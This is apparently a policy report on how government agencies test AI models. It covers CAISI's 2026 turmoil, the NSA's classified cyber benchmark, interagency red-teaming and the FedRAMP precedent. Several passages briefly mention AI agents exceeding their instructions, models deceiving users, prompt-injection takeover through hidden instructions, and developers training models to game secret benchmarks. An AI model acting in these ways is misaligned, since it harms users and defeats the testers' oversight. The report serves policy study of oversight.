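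The 2025 successor, M-25-21, reduces independent review to one part of the impact assessment, and any suitable person inside the agency can do the review. This is weaker mainly because the reviewer may have a lower rank. A Chief AI Officer who objects can probably stop a launch, while a junior analyst's comments may only be recorded in an appendix. The official who accepts the risk must still sign, but may also be the one who wants the tool.

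Both versions rule out only reviewers who were directly involved in developing the system. That makes sense when an agency builds its own software, but the vendor developed the claims tool, so read literally, the rule could let the office that chose the tool also supply the reviewer. The reviewers listed in 2024 were not all disinterested either, because part of a Chief AI Officer's job is to get the agency using AI.

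Agencies already have inspectors general, who are more independent than an in-house testing team because they work within a department but don't answer to the managers who run its programmes. This helps explain why it was VA's inspector general who reported that nobody was centrally checking staff's prompts. But inspectors general usually review systems already in use, and far too few of them to replace testing before launch.

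A central tester can also have a reason to want a system used. GSA runs USAi to spread the use of AI, and since September it has charged agencies for the platform. If a bad evaluation would drive customers away, GSA has a mild version of the benefits agency's problem. CAISI has no such stake in what an agency buys.

### CAISI's year

CAISI's trouble in 2026 came from political leaders. In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre, but the White House intervened to remove Burns four days into the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon. According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), the job went to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in President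 Trump's first term.

At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI. They were Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The invitation became public only in October, when the news site The Information reported it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

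In early May, the government announced CAISI's agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section describing the agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reports. The agreements may well have continued, because Transformer's sources said CAISI was still testing advanced models.

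In June, shortly after President Trump signed an executive order on advanced models, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Wall Street Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. Those sources said some officials believed the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

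Fall resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. In October, The Information reported that the White House planned to bring in three senior CAISI officials, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In early November, when CAISI still had no permanent director, two former officials told the Associated Press that its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News.

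### What CAISI still publishes

The halt was narrower than some reports suggest. NIST's list of CAISI publications includes three assessments of Chinese models published after the halt, on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI has also continued to issue guidance. In October it published NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which advises on handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. (CISA is the federal civilian cyber-defence agency.) In November it published a draft on measuring uplift, with comments open until February 22, 2027.

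The list includes no assessment of an American model from this period, and that gap began before the halt. The US and UK institutes published joint tests of American models in late 2024, but the model assessments on the list since the 2025 renaming all appear to be of Chinese models. American models are still used for comparison. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the best American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while Kimi K3 completed 17.

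This is little help to the benefits agency, which would almost certainly buy an American model. It can learn from CAISI (2026) that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison, but it can't look up CAISI's findings on the model its claims tool uses.

### Secrecy and coordination

The first of the administration's two reasons for these changes was national security. The order to stop publishing came as officials worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. An attacker might use detailed reports on what models can do to choose one.

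CAISI's publications weaken this argument. In July, CAISI told the public that Kimi K3's safeguards hadn't stopped the model from attempting offensive hacking, and that the model had completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot was about to release Kimi K3 for anyone to download, so an attacker could have found that information very useful.

But CAISI has a reasonable case for treating American and Chinese models differently. It can tell an American company about a weakness privately and give it time to fix the problem before anyone else finds out. Once people have downloaded a Chinese model, warning its maker privately won't fix their copies, and a public warning may be the only way to protect potential users. This justifies delaying some reports and leaving out technical detail, but not withholding every result on American models indefinitely.

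The second reason was coordination. A White House official told The Information that problems working with the Commerce Department showed that CAISI's leadership should be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. When the Journal asked about the halt, a spokeswoman similarly called the President's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort".

Transformer's account of events in June gives this some support. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted access to it, but the results had little influence on the decision. Business leaders and officials with access to the President had more influence. Even an independent tester isn't much use if its findings don't reach the people making the decision.

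ABC News reports that some people think closeness to the White House could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. UK AISI is a partial example, with close ties to ministers and a much larger budget. But those ties may be as much a result of its good work as a cause of its influence.

Closeness to the White House also has drawbacks for agencies. A White House adviser can be candid because the results stay private, but an agency choosing a model needs to see them. Senior officials also disagree at times. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, so a CAISI that reports to Cairncross could end up on one side of an internal dispute.

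According to ABC News, some critics worry that the White House might politicise decisions about matters such as cybersecurity, and that CAISI's findings might be softened to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermines trust in its oversight of AI. There is no public evidence that anyone altered a CAISI test result. But such evidence would be hard to find while the results for American models are unpublished, which is a good reason to publish them.

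### Objections from Congress

Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 30 (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the administration's security aims and wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together. But he argued that published findings help other researchers and developers, and that CAISI's work on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the two officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which leaves them wide discretion.

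Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, was harsher. His letter to Lutnick of August 13, which the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) released, asked for the specific justification for removing CAISI's directors, taking down the agreements and blocking the reports. (Khanna wrote at one point that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns, but elsewhere in the letter he described Fall as having resigned.)

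Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study these and, as appropriate, publish its results. CAISI's summary of its GLM-5.2 assessment is consistent with his complaint, because it covers capabilities and safeguards but not propaganda. The Kimi K3 report is weaker evidence, because the testers ran only selected hacking tests and said this was because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

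Both letters are mainly about competition with China. Neither Budd nor Khanna argued that federal agencies need CAISI's results to buy AI safely, although those agencies are the readers most directly affected.

### Testers who need the vendor's consent

Companies voluntarily let CAISI test unreleased American models, and a company that dislikes the results can stop. Suppose a developer gives CAISI ten models a year, and there is a 20% chance it will withdraw for a year if CAISI publishes an embarrassing finding. By publishing, CAISI would lose two tests on average. An honest director could decide that two future tests would help the public more than one report, and keep the finding private. If every director reasons this way, the public will seldom see the worst results.

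CAISI's publications fit this pattern, because CAISI doesn't depend on a Chinese developer's goodwill once the model is available for download. But they also fit the simpler explanation that the White House asked for reports on Chinese models and later stopped the other reports. The public record isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

CAISI's mission may add to the problem. NIST gives it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", as well as testing. When Lutnick renamed the centre in 2025, he said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", as quoted in Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to another department, partly because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic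 growth.

Dependence on consent doesn't always make a tester timid. UK AISI depends on it too, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have printed its findings about vulnerabilities in their own documentation. Companies also gain from a respected outside test, which may be why OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. (It could also be that OpenAI finds CAISI undemanding, and the request alone doesn't settle which.)

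Vendors can also influence a test by helping to write it. Scale AI built DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that FedScoop reported on. In 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale, and Meta's models are among those GSA has offered on USAi. There's no sign that the purchase affected the benchmark, but agencies should know about the connection before they use it to compare Meta's models with a rival's.

Testers often come from the vendors, because many of the experts work there. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led alignment work at OpenAI. Concern about conflicts of interest could have justified keeping Burns away from tests of Anthropic's models. A rule that staff don't test their former employers' products would have addressed that concern without CAISI losing its director.

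An agency with its own testers has a different kind of leverage over a vendor, because it is a paying customer and GSA's contract clause gives it a right to test the model it has bought. It doesn't need the developer's goodwill. But this leverage shrinks after the purchase. Once the benefits agency has retrained its caseworkers and retired the old software, a failed test is a problem for the agency too, and its managers may be as reluctant as the vendor to hear about it.

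### Which safeguards would help?

Moving tests back to the agencies would give testers little protection from political leaders. The heads of the 24 large agencies answer to the same president, and the order to stop using Anthropic's technology covered agencies across the government. OMB can also change what every agency tests for with a single memorandum, as it did on ideological neutrality. Separate teams do make it harder to suppress a finding quietly, because more people know about it.

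A statute would help CAISI by making interference slower and more visible. The Commerce Department can rename the centre or change its duties without a vote in Congress, though pending bills would write the centre into law. Khanna had to write a letter asking why Burns was removed. If Burns had held a post like the Pentagon test director's, the President would have had to give Congress the reasons.

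Laws like this work only if presidents follow them. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed VA's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone. The VA inspector general's office still published its criticism of the department's chat tools in 2026, which suggests that an office with an established duty to report can keep doing so after losing its leader.

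A fixed term for the director would probably do less. It protects a director only if the law also limits the President's power to end the term early. Since 2020, the Supreme Court has struck down such limits at two agencies led by a single director. Even without those limits, a term would set a normal departure date, so an early departure would attract attention.

A duty to publish looks the most useful, because the public and other agencies would notice a missing report. Congress could require CAISI to publish a summary of each assessment within, for example, 60 days of a model's release, and to give agencies a restricted version with technical details. Officials who wanted to withhold the summary for security reasons would have to tell Congress why. CAISI could also tell developers that the law requires it to publish, which would make it harder for a company to treat a bad report as a betrayal.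 But a company could still refuse to take part, so the duty would work best alongside a legal right of access to models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that people shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" alone. If CAISI published enough about its methods for another laboratory to repeat a test, agencies could use the result without first deciding whether CAISI's director was independent.

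Separate funding protects a tester from a department that would like to spend the money elsewhere. The Pentagon test office already has separate funding, since the President's budget must list its funds separately, but Hegseth still halved its staff. A law for CAISI could also set a minimum number of testers. Charging developers for tests would free CAISI from Congress's yearly funding decisions, but its income would then depend on the companies it tests, unless the law made the fee compulsory and fixed the amount in advance.

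## How are models tested for classified and military use?

A duty to publish can't apply to every test. For example, an intelligence agency might want a tool that translates intercepted messages and flags the urgent ones. A realistic test needs real intercepts, and publishing even the score could reveal to a foreign government which of its channels the agency can read. A civilian central evaluation service would struggle to run this test.

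### Why secrecy strains a single civilian service

The testers would need security clearances. A central team can clear some of its staff, but this splits the team and loses some of the benefit of sharing. In the earlier queue example, a service that could finish 10 tests a month, with 8 arriving, returned results in half a month. Suppose a quarter of the requests are classified and the service reserves a quarter of its capacity for them. The average classified test then takes:

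1 ÷ (2.5 − 2) = 2 months

The other tests take about 20 days. Cleared staff could help with ordinary work when they have nothing secret to do, but uncleared staff can't help with secret work.

Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so the vendor has to install a copy of the model inside the network. That copy may stay the same for months while the commercial version changes. A central report on the current commercial version would then describe a model the agency doesn't have. Testing software that relies on an outside model to mark the answers would also need a copy of that model inside the network.

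The best test data may also be secret. In its memo on military benchmarking, the Federation of American Scientists argues that the Pentagon should do its own red-teaming because outside vendors are unlikely to fully replicate its classified knowledge of threats or the unusual cases from its missions.

Defence customers often get a different model, too. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the President told national security agencies to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology for their missions. In June 2025 Anthropic announced models for national security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material. Evaluators could learn little about such a version from a civilian test of how often the public model refuses a dangerous request.

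Even agencies that do similar work can have unequal access to models. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), the NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, but CISA did not. Anthropic had held the model back because of its hacking abilities, and CISA has to defend civilian government networks against such models.

A civilian body can still test models in secret. CAISI's agreements with developers allow for testing in classified environments, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards.

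### The order of June 2, 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the NSA the leading role in one kind of classified test. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities (roughly, how good a model is at hacking). They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

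The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, is consulted through NIST's director on the design of the process, but isn't listed among those consulted on the determination.

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can:

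- ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. President Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the shorter period would let companies comply without delaying releases.

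Thirty days is a short time for a thorough test. At the pace UK AISI described in 2024, automated tests and a round of human attacks could take most of a month, before expert red-teaming had started. The NSA may be faster and have more computing power, but it would still have to decide quickly which models its best people should test.

The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* explains that developers who take part still decide when to release their models. It describes the order as adding a classified layer to the Commerce Department's existing voluntary testing.

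### What has been set up since

In early August the White House said it had completed the framework on time. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but not public. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would get the details. This would exclude outside researchers and allied governments.

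Unnamed sources have disclosed some details. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models, whose weights developers keep private, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. One source said that neither condition was clearly defined. Under the framework, companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies would run the review. The models would be kept in high-security environments that log access in detail.

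The framework appears not to cover models that anyone can download, including the Chinese models that worry US officials most. CAISI has tested several of these Chinese models separately.

The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). By then, federal agencies faced a lawsuit amid allegations that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026).

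It is unclear how much testing has taken place under the order. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in late August, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or getting a model in order to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba's remarks didn't establish that companies had begun handing over unreleased models under the programme.

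The NSA also wants these models for its own work. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the agency was experimenting with Mythos, both to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A model that is very good at hacking is a warning to both CISA and the NSA, but the NSA also has a reason to acquire it. The NSA therefore has a stake in what happens to the models it assesses, which CAISI mostly lacks, although this doesn't mean the NSA would distort a test.

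More recent reporting suggests the review may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. The administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which the article does not name. The administration also asked companies to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption.

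Two days later, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI, as Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, the agency didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. A request to pause research is different from a failed test, and either could happen without a formal licensing system. Outsiders can't tell how often models fail, or whether a company that ignored a failed test would face consequences.

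### A benchmark that developers can't contest

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that developers can decline the program but not the label, Breaking Defense reported. The NSA applies the label using a classified benchmark that the developer can neither see nor contest. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know beforehand whether a model will cross the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, although it usually can comment on a federal standard.

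This matters because benchmark scores depend a good deal on luck. Suppose the threshold is solving 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and a model has a 45% chance of solving each one, independently of the others. It will reach the threshold about 18% of the time. A model with a 55% chance, which should get the label, will miss the threshold about 13% of the time. With 400 tasks and the same pass mark of half, the weaker model would reach it less than 3% of the time. A developer who knew the number of tasks could ask for more runs in a close case. Under this order, the developer may never find out that the case was close.

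The NSA has good reasons to keep the tasks secret. A company could train its model to do well or badly on them, and tasks based on unfixed flaws in real software would be useful to attackers. But the NSA could still publish how many tasks there are, how it deals with close scores, and how a developer can request a retest. The order allows the government to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials could share some of this without a new order.

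The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

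This seems like a sensible way to get a second opinion without publishing secrets. However, these centres work under Pentagon contracts, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so they would be more independent of developers than of the NSA, whose work they would be checking.

Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, told Fortune that oversight belongs in a civilian agency and should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". VandeHei makes the main opposing argument, that only the NSA has the skill and staff to red-team the top models. That claim is too strong, given what CAISI and UK AISI have done, but the NSA knows a great deal about codebreaking and foreign hackers that CAISI couldn't learn on a budget of $15 million.

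### How TRAINS pools specialists

CAISI can already borrow such people through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it set up in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members: the Pentagon, including its AI office and the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, participants came from more than 10 agencies.

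Members lend expertise, equipment and other resources. Together they develop evaluation methods, assess risks and do red-teaming in fields that include nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security. Evaluators from other agencies can also take part in CAISI's tests of models from companies with agreements.

This kind of arrangement can let an agency help test a model without sharing its classified information. Suppose CAISI wants to know whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. CAISI has the agreement with the developer, but an Energy Department laboratory has the scientists who know which answers are right, and many of those answers are classified. The laboratory could write the questions, then run them and mark the answers on its own secure computers. It could then tell CAISI that the model gave no useful help beyond a certain step, without handing over the questions.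 The scientists could also keep their laboratory jobs, which helps when each model needs only a couple of weeks of their time.

CAISI would have to take the laboratory's marking largely on trust, though. If the laboratory marked too harshly or used poor questions, people outside it might not notice. A second laboratory with the right clearances could mark a sample of the same answers, which would take little work for a result this important.

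TRAINS has no evident power to block a model or approve one for use. The June order doesn't mention the taskforce, which has published little about its findings. Its work concerns dangerous capabilities, so it would not usually tell the intelligence agency whether the translation tool mistakes a joke for a threat. The agency that uses a tool still has to find that out and accept the risk.

### The Pentagon's shared contract

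The Pentagon has tried to make testing easier to buy. In February 2021 the JAIC, then the Pentagon's AI centre, invited bids for testing work that would serve the Pentagon and "the entire U.S. government", according to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence*. The contract had a ceiling of more than $249 million.

*Test and Evaluation Services*, from the centre's successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), describes the resulting blanket purchase agreement, a standing contract from which offices can order as needed. Under it, vetted companies offer to test algorithms, whole systems, performance in operation, and how people work with the tool. CDAO intends to be the "central hub" for such services. All federal agencies can order from the agreement, and CDAO expects an order to take less than 90 days from start to finish.

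Under this contract, companies do the testing and the office that orders it decides how to use the results. The arrangement therefore combines in-house testing with central purchasing. The benefits agency could in principle use it to test the claims tool with its own forms and caseworkers. But the agency would still need someone who could write a good order and recognise a poor report, and the vendor might update the model before the order was complete. Figures on how much civilian agencies have used the contract are hard to find.

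A shared contract doesn't by itself create common standards. The Federation of American Scientists complained in a memo that the Pentagon still lacked standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks and relied on pilots led by vendors. One of those vendors, Scale AI, was helping the Pentagon develop tests while building AI tools for its regional commands. The Federation recommended that the Pentagon keep benchmarks and results in a central store and have its own staff lead the tests.

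### What Congress has required

Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, sets up a team from across the Pentagon, under CDAO's chief, to assess AI models. The Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by 2028, and the team ends by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, a summary in a database of AI laws. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives a deadline of June 2027 for a department-wide framework, which must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and principles for ethical use.

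According to Lawfare, the same act directs the intelligence agencies to set testing standards for common uses of AI, with the amount of testing based on risk. In both cases, Congress has centralised testing methods more than the testing itself.

Section 1533 doesn't appear to move the decision to accept risk to the new team. Under the Pentagon's existing standard for system safety, a programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, but a high one goes to the official in charge of buying for the whole military service. The separate office that oversees operational tests of major weapons reports its findings but doesn't accept the risk.

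### Testing where the secrets are

Several defence and intelligence bodies test models themselves. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, has built its own testing environment using GPUs, the kind of chips that run AI. Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says* reports that the office uses AI for jobs such as satellite tasking (deciding what each satellite should look at). An outside tester would need to know what the satellites can do, which is among the office's most closely guarded information.

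In 2026 the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking and cyber-defence command, set up a joint task force to work out how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified networks. According to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks*, the NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the technical expertise and a Cyber Command officer leads the task force. The officer's leadership could give the models' future users more say than if the NSA ran the group alone.

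The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps, has tried centralising testing by type of data. In June 2024 it announced a pilot to accredit AI models for geospatial intelligence using a standard evaluation framework. Many commands might use a model that finds vehicles in satellite images, so it makes sense for the agency that knows the images best to evaluate it once. But a model that finds tanks well in a desert may do badly in a snowy forest, so commanders would still have to check local conditions and take responsibility for acting on the model's output.

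### The British defence rules

The UK Ministry of Defence has firmer rules than most British departments. Its directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, came out in November 2024 and applies across defence, including to AI the ministry buys. Teams must plan for testing throughout a system's life and show that it meets the ministry's ethical principles, including reliability. Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

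The project team arranges the tests, often with its supplier or government scientists. The directive doesn't create a central body to test every system. Where a system could endanger life, British defence's general safety rules make a named "duty holder" in the chain of command personally responsible for the risk. That gives the duty holder a strong reason to question the tests closely, but this won't help much if they can't understand the answers.

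| Arrangement | Who tests | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Classified cyber benchmark | The NSA, with other agencies | The developer decides on release, and each agency on its own use |
| TRAINS | CAISI and specialists from member agencies | Each agency that uses the model |
| CDAO contract | Vetted companies | The office that will use the system |
| Section 1533 | The Pentagon, under a common framework | Apparently the usual official for each programme |
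| NGA accreditation | NGA, to a common standard | The agency or command that uses the model |
| JSP 936 | The project team, often with outside help | The duty holder, or a senior official |

### Does classified work need a second centre?

Classified work probably needs both a second centre and in-house teams. Some tests, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended military network, need secret knowledge but would have the same result for every user. Repeating them in each intelligence agency would be wasteful, and CAISI can't do them all. In the United States, the NSA is the natural place for the second centre, ideally with an outside assessor who has the right clearances.

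The translation tool needs an in-house test for the same reasons as the claims tool. The intelligence agency has the intercepts and the analysts, and it knows how much harm a missed message would do. Sending intercepts to a central tester would also create another place they could leak from. A central team with security clearances could still supply software and methods for the agency to use on its own network.

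Having two centres creates a risk that each assumes the other has tested something. The NSA's benchmark covers hacking, so a model could pass it and still deceive users or help someone build a biological weapon. TRAINS is the obvious place for CAISI and the NSA to agree on who tests what, since both belong to it.

Civilian agencies lose little by not seeing most of the secret tests. The benefits agency has no use for the details of how a model attacked a simulated military network. But it would want to know if the testers had found an easy way to take control of the model with hidden instructions, because a claimant could try the same thing. The halt to CAISI's reviews of American models makes this problem worse, because agencies can't look for such findings in a public review instead.

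The testers could tell agencies what to do without explaining how they knew. For example, a notice could name the affected version of a model and advise agencies not to let it open outside documents while it has access to personal records. Even a notice without details gives attackers a hint, so the testers might have to wait until the developer had a fix, or send the notice only to agencies that use the model.

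The June order doesn't require such notice. It directs officials to help civilian agencies get access to cyber-defence tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, but it mentions sharing the assessments only with developers and researchers. A civilian agency could therefore receive one of these models to defend its network without learning the results of the NSA's tests.

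## What happened when other kinds of testing were centralised?

Governments centralised the testing of other technologies long before they bought language models. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services (software and computing power that agencies rent over the internet) so that many US agencies can reuse one review. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program certifies the parts of products that handle encryption. Britain's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre examined telecoms equipment from one company, the Chinese firm Huawei, in great detail.

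### FedRAMP's presumption of adequacy

OMB set up FedRAMP in 2011, and GSA runs it. Before then, each agency vetted cloud services itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal rules differently.

FedRAMP does little testing of its own, so it is closer to a central sign-off than to a central evaluation service. The cloud company hires and pays an accredited private firm to assess its product. Usually an agency that wants the product then sponsors it by reviewing the evidence and authorising its own use. FedRAMP's staff check the package and add the product to a public list.

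A 2022 law gives that sign-off legal force. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (Young, 2024), OMB's instructions to agencies, explains that an agency must presume an authorised product's security assessment is adequate for systems at the same level of sensitivity or lower. The agency can set the presumption aside if it has a "demonstrable need" for more security, or if the package is "wholly or substantially deficient". It must then tell FedRAMP and, if it issues a new authorisation, record what was wrong with the old package. The presumption lasts only while the provider meets monitoring requirements.

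Each agency still has to accept its own risk, and a senior official must sign a separate authorisation before the agency uses the product. Young states that FedRAMP's approval isn't an endorsement.

OMB's AI rules tell agencies to reuse one another's assessments, but they don't presume that an existing assessment is adequate. If they did, the benefits agency would have to justify testing its claims tool again after GSA had evaluated the model. That would be reasonable for a hate-speech test. But the agency could almost always show a need to test the tool on its own medical files, so requiring it to justify those tests would mostly create paperwork.

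### Cost, delay and bypassing

Agencies have reused FedRAMP's work extensively. The 24 large agencies' use of its authorisations grew from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023, according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024). By then 300 services had been through the process, so on average about five large agencies used each one. But use was uneven, and 13 of the 24 agencies used fewer than 50 authorisations each.

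It is much harder to say how much this saved. Agencies' estimates of the cost of sponsoring one product ran from $12,000 to $706,000, and providers' estimates of their own costs ran from $300,000 to $3.7 million. The estimates varied partly because they covered different costs. One provider gave only its assessor's fee, while another included staff and rebuilding work. Twelve years after OMB set up the programme, partly to reduce costs, GAO concluded that OMB couldn't tell whether it was meeting that goal. OMB has since told agencies to report what they spend.

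The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated a cost of about $380,000 for each of the 27 products it sponsored. If five agencies each did that work for the same product, they would spend $1.9 million. Doing it once could save up to $1.5 million, less what the other four agencies spend reading the package. That is a good return, but the savings go to the four agencies that waited, and the first agency still pays for the work.

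This gave agencies a reason to wait for another agency to sponsor a service first. Four providers told GAO that they had trouble finding a sponsor, and that some agencies wanted to use a service without taking on the cost of sponsoring it. Officials at five of the six agencies GAO questioned said they lacked the money, staff or time. Agencies would probably also wait for one another if they shared AI tests without a central budget to pay for them.

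Providers could also go directly to a joint board of three agencies, but that route had delays too. One company submitted its package and couldn't get a progress update for several months. OMB dropped the route in its July 2024 redesign. The House Oversight Committee (2024) complained to GSA that this left companies already partway through with "indefinite uncertainty and monitoring costs". The committee had asked about this problem the previous November.

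Many agencies bypassed FedRAMP for some cloud services, although OMB required them to use it. In GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), 15 of the 24 large agencies said they didn't always use FedRAMP. One used 90 unauthorised services, and the other 14 used 157 between them. In early fiscal 2023, nine agencies, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP, still reported using unauthorised services. Some services met a special need or were older than FedRAMP. OMB also wasn't properly checking that agencies complied, and GAO didn't confirm until fiscal 2025 that OMB had a working process for doing so.

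Agencies have also been inconsistent in doing the work that FedRAMP leaves to them. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) looked at two cloud systems in each of four agencies and found full continuous monitoring for only three of the eight. For one system, the Small Business Administration couldn't show that it had reviewed the provider's security reports or collected the system's activity logs. Eight systems are too few to generalise from, but continuous monitoring is the duty that most resembles retesting an AI tool after an update. Retesting a model is also much harder than reading a provider's monthly report.

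### The authorisation of GCC High

FedRAMP's most disputed decision was about Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), Microsoft's package of email, meeting and office software for sensitive government data. In March 2026, ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reconstructed the review from internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department authorised GCC High for itself in early 2020 and sent it to FedRAMP that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. They started with the email service alone and never got the detail they wanted. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 "technical deep dive" sessions, FedRAMP's interim director ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again. (480 hours is 12 weeks of full-time work for one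 person, so the reviewers spent most of those three and a half years waiting.)

By then the Justice Department depended on the product. Its chief information officer sat beside Microsoft's representative at a meeting that December and criticised FedRAMP's work. A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which got through only two of the many services in the package. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture" but still recommended authorisation with conditions, because a refusal would affect the agencies already using GCC High. FedRAMP authorised it on December 26, 2024, and warned of unknown risks in a cover report.

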